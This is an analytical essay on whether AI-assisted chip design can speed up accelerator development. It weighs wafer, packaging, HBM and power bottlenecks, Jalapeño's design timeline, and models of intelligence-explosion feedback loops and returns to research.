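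TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers, so it largely determines the supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company's 3-nanometer output rose from 72,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. A new factory usually takes two to three years to build and longer to reach full output, so most of the wafers made in 2026 come from factories that TSMC decided to build by about 2023.

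Until recently, AI companies could get more advanced wafers by outbidding other buyers instead of waiting for new factories. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 percent of advanced wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into products like phones and PCs. A 3-nanometer wafer costs about $20,000, but logic dies account for only 13 to 14 percent of what the four companies spend on chip components, according to Epoch AI. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices, the parts for an accelerator would cost about 14 percent more. Nvidia could absorb that increase more easily than most phone makers.

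This may not work for much longer. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Rubin moves Nvidia's largest product from the 5-nanometer family to 3 nanometers. Better design helps directly with this shortage, because more small dies fit on each wafer and a better architecture gets more work out of each die.

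TSMC's expansion depends on ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print a chip's finest features. An EUV machine costs a couple of hundred million dollars, and customers typically order it a year or more ahead. ASML relies on specialist suppliers, such as Zeiss for the mirrors, that take years to add capacity.

Memory makers also use ASML's EUV machines. Epoch AI mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's. The money could get SK Hynix more machines, but in the short run it would mostly redirect ASML's output rather than increase it. Chip designers can't speed up ASML either, so they can ease the shortage only by needing fewer wafers for the same amount of computing.

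### Packaging

TSMC also decides how much CoWoS packaging capacity to build, and it can expand packaging much faster than wafer production. Analysts whose estimates Epoch AI collected put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and they expect 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. These are wafers of interposers, the thin wiring layers that connect the processor dies to the memory. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage has since eased, though the four big designers still take 80 to 85 percent of the supply.

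If capacity grows steadily through 2026, it averages about 85,000 wafers a month, or roughly a million for the year. If each wafer yields 15 usable Blackwell-sized packages, TSMC could package about 15 million accelerators. That is a little more than the 13 million estimated from computing power, which makes sense if packaging is no longer the tightest limit.

Average packaging capacity in 2026 is about 1.6 times that of 2025. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold over the same period, each packaging wafer has to carry about 1.6 times as much computing power as before. On this rough calculation, better chips contribute as much to the growth as additional packaging does.

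### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the scarcest of the chip components. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control its supply. In May, Epoch AI described all three as effectively sold out and expected the bottleneck to last through 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected HBM shipments alone to estimate how many GPUs the industry can produce through 2027.

Demand for HBM grows faster than the number of accelerators because each new generation carries more of it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and its B300 has 288. The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

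Memory makers can convert some lines from ordinary memory to HBM, which leaves less memory for phones and PCs. To make more HBM than that, they need new factories, which usually take two years or more to build and equip. Building them is also risky, because memory prices have repeatedly collapsed after the industry built too much. Customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, which would shift some of that risk to the customers.

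A better processor die doesn't increase the supply of HBM, but it can make better use of the existing supply. A chip that works well with 4-bit numbers needs half as much memory for a model's weights as one that uses 8-bit numbers. Compressing the intermediate results stored for each user, as Verkor's VerTQ does, would let the same memory serve more people.

### Electricity and grid connections

Electricity limits how many accelerators can run, not how many TSMC can make. Data center companies choose the sites, but utilities, grid operators and governments decide when a site gets power, and connecting it to the grid can take longer than constructing the building. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years.

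The International Energy Agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The limits on growth the agency names include packaging, memory, delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and the agency expects some won't be built.

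At about 1.5 kilowatts each, somewhat more than a Jalapeño uses, the 13 million accelerators estimated for 2026 would draw roughly 20 gigawatts before cooling. Running at full load all year, they would consume about 170 terawatt-hours, a third of the increase that the agency projects by 2030. Either data centers will use more electricity than the agency projects, or chip sales will have to slow, or new chips will have to do much more per watt and replace old ones.

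Delays also reduce the capacity in use. If the total computing power sold grows 2.6-fold a year and chips wait three months to be switched on, about a fifth of that total is idle. With a six-month wait, nearly two-fifths is idle.

Better chip design eases the power shortage more than any of the others. Based on OpenAI's tests, a data center could serve 50 to 90 percent more tokens with Jalapeño than with Blackwell on the same grid connection.

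### What a 10 percent smaller die adds

The effect of a design improvement on output depends on which input runs out first. For an accelerator with two compute dies and eight memory stacks, like Blackwell or Rubin, the limit on production is:

accelerators = the smallest of (compute dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (available packages)

Suppose TSMC's wafers provide 30 million good dies, enough for 15 million accelerators. If engineers reduce the die's area by 10 percent, the same wafers provide about 33.3 million dies (30 million / 0.9), enough for 16.7 million accelerators, an increase of 11 percent. The real increase would be slightly larger, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect and wastes less space at the wafer's round edge.

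But if memory makers deliver only 104 million HBM stacks, Nvidia can finish 13 million accelerators with or without the smaller die.

The gain in packaging lies in between. If the compute dies cover 60 percent of the interposer, shrinking them by 10 percent makes the interposer up to 6 percent smaller, so each packaging wafer holds up to 6 percent more interposers. The gain could be zero, because the memory stacks stay the same size and still have to fit along the edges of the dies.

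| Scarcest input | Extra accelerators from a 10 percent smaller die |
|---|---|
| Wafers | About 11 percent |
| Packaging | 0 to 6 percent |
| HBM | None |

Even when HBM is scarcest, a smaller die has some value. Nvidia could buy 10 percent fewer wafers, but this would cut component costs by only about 1.4 percent, since logic makes up about 14 percent of them. It would probably gain more by keeping the die the same size and filling the freed space with arithmetic units. Each accelerator could then train models up to 11 percent faster with the same amount of memory, provided memory speed wasn't the limit. It would be no faster at generating answers for a few users at a time.

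Ten percent is also generous, well above rough estimates of how much die area AI-designed circuits have freed in the H100 and Jalapeño.

### Two views of the shortage

Supply may be what limits the hardware feedback loop in 2026, and faster chip design can't do much about it. HBM is sold out, so new accelerators mostly use memory that would have gone to existing ones. This fits TrendForce's forecast that Blackwell would make up for most of the shortfall in Rubin chips. More AI labor wouldn't remove the limit either. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. Even if each agent did only a tenth as much work as an engineer, the 3,000 person-years of work on a new GPU would need only a very small share of them.

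Demand also far exceeds what a faster design team could satisfy. Epoch AI notes that the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has one estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold. The comparison is loose because many of those tokens may come from small models that need little computing power. But if demand does grow faster than supply, AI companies will have to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

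On the opposite reading, a shortage makes good design more valuable. A company that wants twice the output but can't get more memory or power needs chips that do twice as much with each memory stack and each watt, because it can't just buy twice as many. Such gains can be large. By Li's figures, capacity to run agents grew nearly 1.8 times as much as computing power did in one year.

This second argument is convincing for improvements in performance per watt and memory use, which raise output however few chips there are. It is much weaker for die area while HBM is the scarcest input. It is also little evidence of AI's contribution. Most of the chips in Li's count come from generations that Nvidia, Google and others designed before language models could do much hardware work, so people deserve most of the credit for those gains.

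Finishing a design sooner can also help during a shortage, if the new chip makes better use of the scarce input. If Rubin provided twice as much computing power as Blackwell per memory stack, releasing it a month earlier would double the computing power from that month's memory. But Rubin needs HBM4 and Blackwell uses HBM3E, so the memory makers would have to switch a month earlier as well.

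## How much sooner a new chip could arrive

Getting a better accelerator a month earlier is useful even when memory is scarce. It is hard to tell how many months AI could save, because most of the published speedups are for single jobs rather than whole chips:

| Case | Speedup or improvement | On the critical path? | Main effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVCell (cell porting) | Ten months to one night | Unclear, and only for a new process node | Less labor, perhaps less time | Published layout tests; only Dally's word for the overnight port |
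| PrefixRL (adders) | Up to 30% smaller | Doesn't shorten the schedule | Better chip | Published tests, but adders are a tiny part of a chip |
| AlphaEvolve (TPU circuits) | No figure | Unknown | Better chip | Google's account, without measurements |
| AlphaChip (block placement) | Months to hours | Possibly | Less time, better chip | Disputed by outside researchers |
| Verification agents | 40 to 50 times | Yes, up to tape-out | Less time | Sellers' claims about unnamed designs |
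| VerCore (small processor) | Perhaps months to 12 hours | Covers the whole design | Less time | Simulated layout, no silicon |
| Jalapeño (whole accelerator) | Nine months to tape-out | Yes | Less time, better chip | Good for the dates, poor for AI's share |
| AMD GPU blocks | A year to under five months | Unknown | Better chip | OpenAI's own estimate of the usual time |
| cuLitho (mask calculation) | Two weeks to eight hours; 20 to 50% at TSMC | Yes | Less time | A customer's figure, but mostly not due to AI |

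The largest speedups either apply to tasks that may not delay the chip or are reported by companies that sell the tools. Mask calculation is definitely on the critical path, and a customer reported its speedup, but the speedup saves less than two weeks. Adding up the savings across stages would require knowing each stage's share of the critical path, which chip companies don't publish. Jalapeño's dates allow a cruder calculation that treats everything before tape-out as one stage.

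### A calculation from Jalapeño's dates

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch at 18 to 24 months. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by an industry analyst, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading accelerator. Neither article cites data, but their figures are close enough for a rough estimate.

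OpenAI took nine months and planned to start deployment by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. If the time after tape-out is the same for a slow design and a fast one, then:

speedup = (usual design time + time after tape-out) ÷ (new design time + time after tape-out)

| | To first deployment | To bulk volume |
|---|---|---|
| Time after tape-out | 13 months | 24 months |
| Total with the usual design time | 31 to 37 months | 42 to 48 months |
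| Total with a nine-month design | 22 months | 33 months |
| Speedup | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Speedup if design took no time | 2.4 to 2.8 | 1.75 to 2 |

Design became 2 to 2.7 times as fast, but the whole project sped up much less. Even if an AI could design a GPU during a ski trip, as Dally wishes, customers would get large numbers of chips at most twice as soon. The 13 months could also be an underestimate, because in early December OpenAI was still negotiating over a site for its first large batch.

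These figures are an upper bound on how much time AI saved on Jalapeño, because they include time saved for other reasons. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Futurum adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing packaging methods for chips of this kind, and expects development to take closer to the usual time without such a partner.

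AI probably did more than shrink circuits, though. According to Futurum, Richard Ho has said his team runs hundreds of agents overnight on verification, timing and area, which usually take up much of a chip's schedule. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure, change the settings and try again. Ho may have been describing OpenAI's current practice rather than what it did in 2025, when the models were weaker.

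Greg Brockman's estimate that AI saved weeks gives a much smaller speedup. If AI saved six weeks, Jalapeño would have taken 23.5 months to reach deployment without it instead of 22, a speedup of 1.07x. Later models could save more, since OpenAI's engineers started with GPT-4o.

### What the result depends on

Suppose the usual design time is 21 months, the midpoint of the range. With nine months for the new design and 13 after tape-out, the speedup is 34/22, or 1.55. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

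| Assumption | Range | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Usual design time | 18 to 24 months | 1.41 to 1.68 |
| Time after tape-out | 24 down to 10 months | 1.36 to 1.63 |
| Start of Jalapeño's design | First hiring (16 months) to initial RTL (9 months) | 1.17 to 1.55 |
| Time saved by AI | 1.5 to 12 months | 1.07 to 1.55 |

The ten months run from the tape-out of Rubin's package to its first production shipments. AI's share of the time saved matters most and is the least certain number. The starting point matters second most, because Futurum counts the usual design time from the concept, while OpenAI counts its nine months from the initial RTL.

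The calculation also assumes that a hurried design is as reliable as a slow one. If the faster pace led to an extra six-month stepping, Jalapeño's 22 months would become 28, and the speedup over the usual 31 to 37 months would fall to between 1.1 and 1.3 times.

Better verification might now save more time than faster design. With design down to nine months, halving it again would save four and a half months. One pass through mask-making, wafer processing and packaging takes about five to six and a half months, so verification that avoids a full extra pass would save more. AI can also shorten the wait after tape-out by writing kernels, as it did for Jalapeño, but only if the software would otherwise be the last part ready.

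### More frequent chips without faster projects

Nvidia isn't the only company that releases chips more often by working on several at once. Meta (2026) says that the industry typically launches a new AI chip every one to two years, while it can release its own, called MTIA, every six months or less. Yet Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) also says that a chip often reaches production two years after its designers predicted what it would have to run. If so, Meta has to develop about four chips at once:

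chips in development = development time ÷ generation interval = 24 ÷ 6 = 4

Meta described four generations of its MTIA chip in March 2026. The MTIA 300 was in production, the 400 had finished its laboratory tests, and the 450 and 500 were due in 2027.

Meta attributes this pace to reuse, not to AI design tools. It builds each accelerator from chiplets, small separate dies for computing, networking and other functions, so its engineers can replace one and keep the rest. The 400, 450 and 500 also share a chassis, rack and network. Like Nvidia's yearly releases, some of these generations are closer to upgrades than new architectures. The 450, for example, has twice the memory bandwidth of the 400 and 75 percent more 4-bit computing power.

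OpenAI is also overlapping its projects. In August 2026, before deploying Jalapeño, it said that the second generation was deep in development and the third was taking shape. Companies don't always make clear whether they mean the time to design one chip or the time between two. Electrek (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants a nine-month "design cycle" for Tesla's AI6 and later chips, which could mean either. The AI5, the chip before the AI6, may not reach volume production until mid-2027.

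If a company has a fixed number of engineers, cheaper design shortens the interval:

generation interval = work per design ÷ number of engineers

If AI halved the work, engineers who now finish one GPU a year could finish one every six months, even if each chip took as long as before from idea to delivery. Labor savings can therefore shorten the interval between chips even when the work saved isn't on the critical path. But NVCell's saving, about 0.2 percent of the work on a GPU, would shorten a one-year interval by less than a day.

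A shorter interval between project starts also helps new ideas reach customers sooner, because they wait less time for the next project. If ideas come up at random times, the average wait is half the interval. With two years of development, an idea takes an average of 36 months to reach customers when a project starts every two years, and 27 months when one starts every six months. That is a speedup of 1.33 with no change in development time, similar to the low end of the estimates from Jalapeño.

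### What limits yearly releases

Releasing chips more often doesn't increase the supply of wafers or HBM. Each new design also needs its own masks and test wafers, which take up factory time that could have gone to chips for sale.

Tuning software for a new chip takes time. In his Singapore lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said that six months of software tuning made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. If a company replaced its chips every six months, customers would often be comparing a new chip running immature software with an old one running well-tuned software. AI-written kernels could ease this limit more than most of the others.

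Customers also need buildings that can hold the new racks. In 2025, the data center trade publication DCD reported that many operators were struggling with the power density of Nvidia's racks, then about 120 kilowatts per rack and heading toward 600. Keeping the same rack for several generations, as Meta does, avoids some of this work. CRN Asia's *How Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are adapting to Nvidia's fast AI Chip* describes a related problem for server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, which have to order the right mix of several generations on sale at once.

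The company also has to earn back the cost of each design, which is easy for Nvidia. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, Dally's figure of 3,000 person-years for a GPU comes to $1.2 billion, or 6 percent of Rubin's sales in its first quarter. A startup that spends $400 million on a design and sells 20,000 chips has to recover $20,000 from each one. If it released designs twice as often and sold half as many of each, it would have to recover $40,000 per chip. Cheaper design could therefore speed up releases more at small companies than at Nvidia, where other factors mostly limit the pace.

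### Where past GPU gains came from

A company that saves design time can also spend it on making the chip better. Dally's figures for the past 12 years show which kinds of improvement have mattered. A 5,000-fold gain is about 12.3 doublings, or roughly one a year:

| Source | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 5 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | About 13 | 3.7 |
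| Finer manufacturing | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1 |
| Two dies per GPU | 2 | 1 |

Shorter numbers help so much because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy to about a quarter. Larger instructions help by reducing the overhead of fetching and decoding, which is down to about 11 percent in the GPUs Nvidia now ships. Eliminating that overhead would improve efficiency by at most 11 percent, so the second-largest source of past gains is nearly exhausted.

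Number formats still have room to improve. Dally expects future chips to use well under 4 bits per number, and he described storing numbers as logarithms to make multiplication more efficient. But he expects less and less from manufacturing. The Cyprus Mail reported in 2023 that he said new processes no longer make each transistor cheaper, so Nvidia has to get its gains from cleverer design.

PrefixRL and AlphaEvolve found somewhat smaller circuits for existing functions, and these circuits don't fall under any of the five sources. Most of the 5,000-fold gain came from changing what the chip does, so AI will probably have to help with architecture to make a large difference to chip quality.

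That work could go faster. Dally co-wrote a 2015 paper showing that most connections in a neural network could be removed without losing accuracy. He then spent four or five years looking for a practical way to exploit this in hardware, and said that several of his published ideas were bad. Nvidia solved the problem in its Ampere chips by requiring a regular pattern with at most two nonzero values in every four. If AI agents could test such ideas in months, the next doubling might arrive years sooner. Nvidia already uses agents to explore architectures, but it hasn't published an example of this kind.

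### What earlier design automation did

Chip companies have greatly reduced design work before. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), part of a joint forecast by the chip industry, estimated that a low-power chip for a handheld organizer cost about $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in tools and methods since 1993. By that estimate, the improvements, which included better layout software and the reuse of finished circuit blocks, had cut the cost about 23-fold in eight years.

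The estimated saving was far larger by 2011. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* gives figures that Andrew Kahng, who later tested AlphaChip, presented in 2013. A chip for a portable consumer device cost about $40 million to design in 2011, but without the advances made between 1993 and 2009 it would have cost $7.7 billion, more than 190 times as much.

Yet design remained expensive and slow. A later ITRS chapter put the cost of hardware design at $15.7 million in 2009, about the same as the 2001 estimate, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same work. According to both editions, design and verification took "months or years". Engineers had used the better tools mainly to design chips with many more transistors. Some of the work had also shifted from design to verification, and by 2001 microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as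 designers.

The savings are partly hypothetical, because companies would have made a simpler chip rather than pay $7.7 billion to design one for a portable device. The data may also be thin. Design & Reuse published a warning that a famous ITRS slide on design costs was reportedly based on a single design from one company. But the conclusion that companies used much of the gain to design more complex chips doesn't depend on the gain's exact size.

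AI might have a different effect, because there is less room to make a single die more complicated. The largest dies have reached the size limit of factory equipment, and finer manufacturing adds fewer transistors than it used to. But companies can still add complexity elsewhere, as Nvidia did with Rubin's second compute die and the platform's six kinds of chip.

### Sooner, better or more kinds of chip

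So far, companies seem to be using the gains from AI for all three. Jensen Huang said in September 2025 that every chip designer at Nvidia already worked with AI, that the chips were better and more numerous as a result, and that Nvidia was hiring more people (The Singju Post, 2025). That sounds more like expansion than a plan to finish the same chips with less work. OpenAI kept its schedule for Jalapeño and used the space saved by smaller arithmetic circuits for more computing power.

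Whether a better chip is worth waiting for depends partly on how fast competitors improve. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors suggested in 2001 that a week of design time was worth about 1 percent of a chip's clock speed. Dally's 5,000-fold gain over 12 years is about 6 percent a month. If competitors improve at that rate, a chip that arrives a month late has to be 6 percent better to make up for the delay. Peak arithmetic speed overstates the gain on real work, so the improvement needed is probably somewhat smaller.

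By this measure, freeing 3 percent of a die for more arithmetic, as Jalapeño's smaller circuits might have done, is worth a delay of about two weeks. PrefixRL's estimated saving on the H100, under 0.02 percent of the area, would justify a delay of less than three hours. Such improvements are worth using when agents can find them while other work continues, but not worth holding up tape-out. A new number format that doubled performance would be worth waiting almost a year for.

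## Whether the loop would speed itself up

The loop would speed itself up only if each better chip made the next project shorter still. Suppose AI cuts development from 34 months to 22, the middle estimate from Jalapeño's dates. If every later chip also takes 22 months, progress is about 1.5 times as fast as before and stays at that pace. In an accelerating loop, the next projects would take 14 months, then 9, then 6.

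Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a loop through chip design would probably accelerate once AI did all the research. They wrote the paper for Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean very fast progress that results from AI systems building better AI systems.

### Three loops and a test

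Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops by what AI improves:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, factories and toolmakers | Many months to make new chips | 65% | 6 |
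| Chip production | All labor for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 |

Chips could improve by six orders of magnitude, or about a millionfold. Only about two of those orders are available within the current technology. The rest would require chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy ordinary computation needs to erase a bit. The authors call their numbers very rough, and the odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

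They expect AI to take over software research first, because chip research is more varied, much of its knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and some of its experiments have to happen in the physical world.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) tests for acceleration using r, the number of times output doubles when all the research done so far doubles. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady. Once total research has doubled, increasing it by another 1 percent takes twice as much work, but there is also twice as much output to do that work. If r is above 1, output grows faster than the work required, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The paper's example is the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. More people grew more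 food and also thought of better ways to farm. Acceleration ends when r falls below 1, for instance near a physical limit.

### Where the five doublings come from

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from an r of about 5. Each doubling of research input used to bring about five doublings of computing per dollar. The number comes from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which divides the yearly growth of computing per dollar by the yearly growth of cumulative research spending:

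| Period | Growth of computing per dollar | Growth of cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The spending figures cover semiconductor research as a whole and come mostly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Davidson uses 5.2 as his central estimate. He calls the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

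The figure passes a simple check. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over 40 years, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which makes r about 4.8. The check uses much of the same spending data, so it isn't independent, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on how Davidson measured computing per dollar.

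The estimate of r depends much more on whose research counts. According to Davidson's report, Nvidia's research spending grew about 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021. If that is the input behind the 28 percent growth for GPUs, r is only 2. This is probably too low, because GPUs also benefit from research at TSMC, whose spending grew only 4 to 5 percent a year. But 5.2 may be too high, because it includes research on memory, phone chips and much else that did little for GPUs. Both figures are also calculated as if research produced all the progress, when some of it came from larger production volumes and manufacturing experience.

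Davidson and colleagues adjust the estimate of r for the loop in three steps. First, they assume thinking makes up 60 percent of the input to chip research, which lowers r from 5 to 3. Then they roughly double it to 6, because better chips can both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. Finally, they lower it to about 4, because the easy discoveries come first. They say it may be lower still if experts are right that current chip technology is nearing its limits.

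With the lower starting figure of 2, the same steps give 1.2, then 2.4, then 1.6. The loop still passes the test, but only because of the doubling in the second step. Without it, r would be 0.8 and progress would slow. So the case for acceleration depends heavily on better chips producing smarter researchers as well as more of them. Odds of 65 percent seem reasonable for an estimate this uncertain, and an r of 4 is closer to the optimistic end than the middle.

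It is also unclear whether r is falling. Davidson's figures for computing per dollar fall from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 afterward. But Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find no sign of falling returns for Moore's law in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), a set of slides on a related economic model. The two measures can differ because a denser chip isn't always proportionally cheaper.

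### The loop with and without a delay

A high r says nothing about how long each round takes. A small model can include both. Let R be all the chip research done so far, and let A be how much research AI can do on a dollar's worth of chips. Then:

A = R^r

new research per year = constant × (A as it was D years ago)

D is the delay between finishing a design and having the chips in use. Suppose A has been doubling every two years with human researchers. At year zero, AI replaces all of them and at first does exactly as much research as they did. Spending on chips stays the same, and AI software doesn't improve.

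With no delay, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. When r is 4, that factor is 0.59, so the first doubling takes 1.6 years, the second 0.9 and the third 0.55. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. No real chip could improve that much, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

Real projects do have a delay. Rubin took about a year from tape-out to its first production shipments, and OpenAI's plans for Jalapeño imply about two years from tape-out to bulk volume. The following table shows how many years it takes for the chips in use to become 2, 10 and 100 times as good, measured by A, assuming that chips designed before year zero keep arriving on the old trend.

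| | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no loop | 2.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| r = 4, no delay | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| r = 4, one-year delay | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| r = 4, two-year delay | 2.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| r = 2, no delay | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| r = 2, two-year delay | 2.0 | 5.6 | 8.7 |

A two-year delay adds about three and a half years to the time needed for a hundredfold improvement, whether r is 4 or 2. When r is 4, that nearly doubles the time. Halving r from 4 to 2 adds only about a year and a half. The delay therefore matters more than the returns, at least within this range, and it is also much easier to measure.

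The loop still accelerates. With an r of 4 and a two-year delay, the first tenfold improvement takes 5.1 years and the next takes 2.2. But for the first two years nobody outside the design teams would notice a difference, because people designed the chips arriving then.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a general version of this result. Ord calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a limited number of steps fit before any particular date, so improvement can't become infinite by then, no matter how large each step is. Improvement can head toward infinity by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

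His example is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the computers reach infinite speed after four years. Ord points out that this would require new generations of chips to arrive ever faster, which has practical limits.

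Mask-making, wafer processing and packaging together take an estimated 22 weeks or more in today's factories. If a full round of the loop could never take less than that, and each round doubled chip performance, performance would grow about fivefold a year. That would be much faster than past growth, but still steady exponential growth. Ord expects many explosions to follow this pattern, with growth rates climbing as AI shortens each round, then leveling off when the rounds can't get any shorter. Progress stops later, when the technology nears its limits.

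### What could hold the loop back

The value of r already accounts for Bloom and colleagues' finding that Moore's law needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep its pace. The finding is often used as an argument against any explosion, since a growing number of AI researchers might also struggle to keep up. But while research effort rose 18-fold, transistor density rose about a millionfold, and in the loop, most of that gain would go back into research. The finding is a stronger objection elsewhere in the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a calibration in which r for general productivity is only 0.32.

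The historical evidence is less encouraging about doing more research in parallel. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, possibly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Human research teams grew over decades, but AI companies could add the equivalent of millions of researchers in a few months, and much of the extra effort might be wasted.

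A more serious obstacle is that chip research needs experiments. Engineers can test an adder in software within seconds, but testing a new transistor requires making one, which can take months in a factory. Davidson and colleagues' 60 percent for thinking is meant to cover this, but its effect depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In economic models of this kind, it usually can to some extent. A thousandfold increase in thinking then speeds up research by 1,000^0.6, or 63 times. If every advance instead needs a fixed amount of physical work that takes 40 percent of the time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1/0.4, or 2.5 times.

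Better simulation and judgment let researchers skip experiments that would have failed, as TSMC hopes to do with its chemistry software. Whether the optimistic or pessimistic assumption holds probably depends on the job. The optimistic one is more plausible for circuits and architecture, where most tests run on computers, and the pessimistic one for new lithography or materials. Ord estimates that designing a successor to EUV lithography would take decades, compared with months for better ways to train a model and seconds for some changes to the software around it.

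Factories also limit how quickly a better design takes effect. Davidson and colleagues note that a factory can begin work on a new design within weeks, but estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. If every new chip were twice as good as the old ones, the average chip after that year would be only 1.5 times as good, because half would still be old. AI companies could reduce this effect by using the newest chips for research. But if HBM or electricity runs short, replacing the old chips takes longer, and better designs help only where they need less of whatever is scarce. Davidson and colleagues' answer is the chip production loop, in which robots build the factories. That loop would start much later, and nothing in Nvidia's or OpenAI's work on chip design directly brings it closer.

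Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. Chip development offers some support for their view. Memory suppliers have to qualify new parts, customers prepare buildings years ahead, and Nvidia's engineers test chips before selling them because mistakes would be expensive. Better AI won't remove these steps unless the companies trust it enough to skip them.

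Chip companies may have stronger reasons to change than most organizations do. A month's lead is worth billions of dollars to Nvidia, and OpenAI went from hiring a chip team to tape-out in about 16 months. But companies can shorten only the delays they control. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap would affect the loop unevenly, since software can score a cell layout but can't easily predict what AI models will need from a chip three years from now.

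### Why software could move first

The software loop avoids most of these delays because a better training method runs on the chips a company already has. A new model takes about three months to train, and some improvements made after training take much less time. But returns to software research seem to be lower. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates an r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the odds of acceleration at about 60 percent, slightly above the figure in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The data behind such estimates vary widely by field, from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for one class of problem-solving software.

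In the model without a delay, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before if r is 1.2, and 0.59 times as long if r is 4. Software would accelerate more gently with each doubling, but it could fit in many more doublings. Forethought also expects an initial jump when AI takes over the research. It estimates that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. At the median, software would make 16 years' worth of progress in the two years that one chip design might need to reach bulk volume.

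The jump is so large because AI companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the difference at orders of magnitude. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that people still did most of the research in older loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. In the software loop, AI would do a growing share of the research, so each advance would speed up more of the work on the next one.

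Software research also depends on hardware, though, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. According to the same paper, slow growth in computing power or data could slow software progress. If a hundred times as many AI researchers share the same chips, each has a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 includes an adjustment for this, but nobody has observed research under those conditions.

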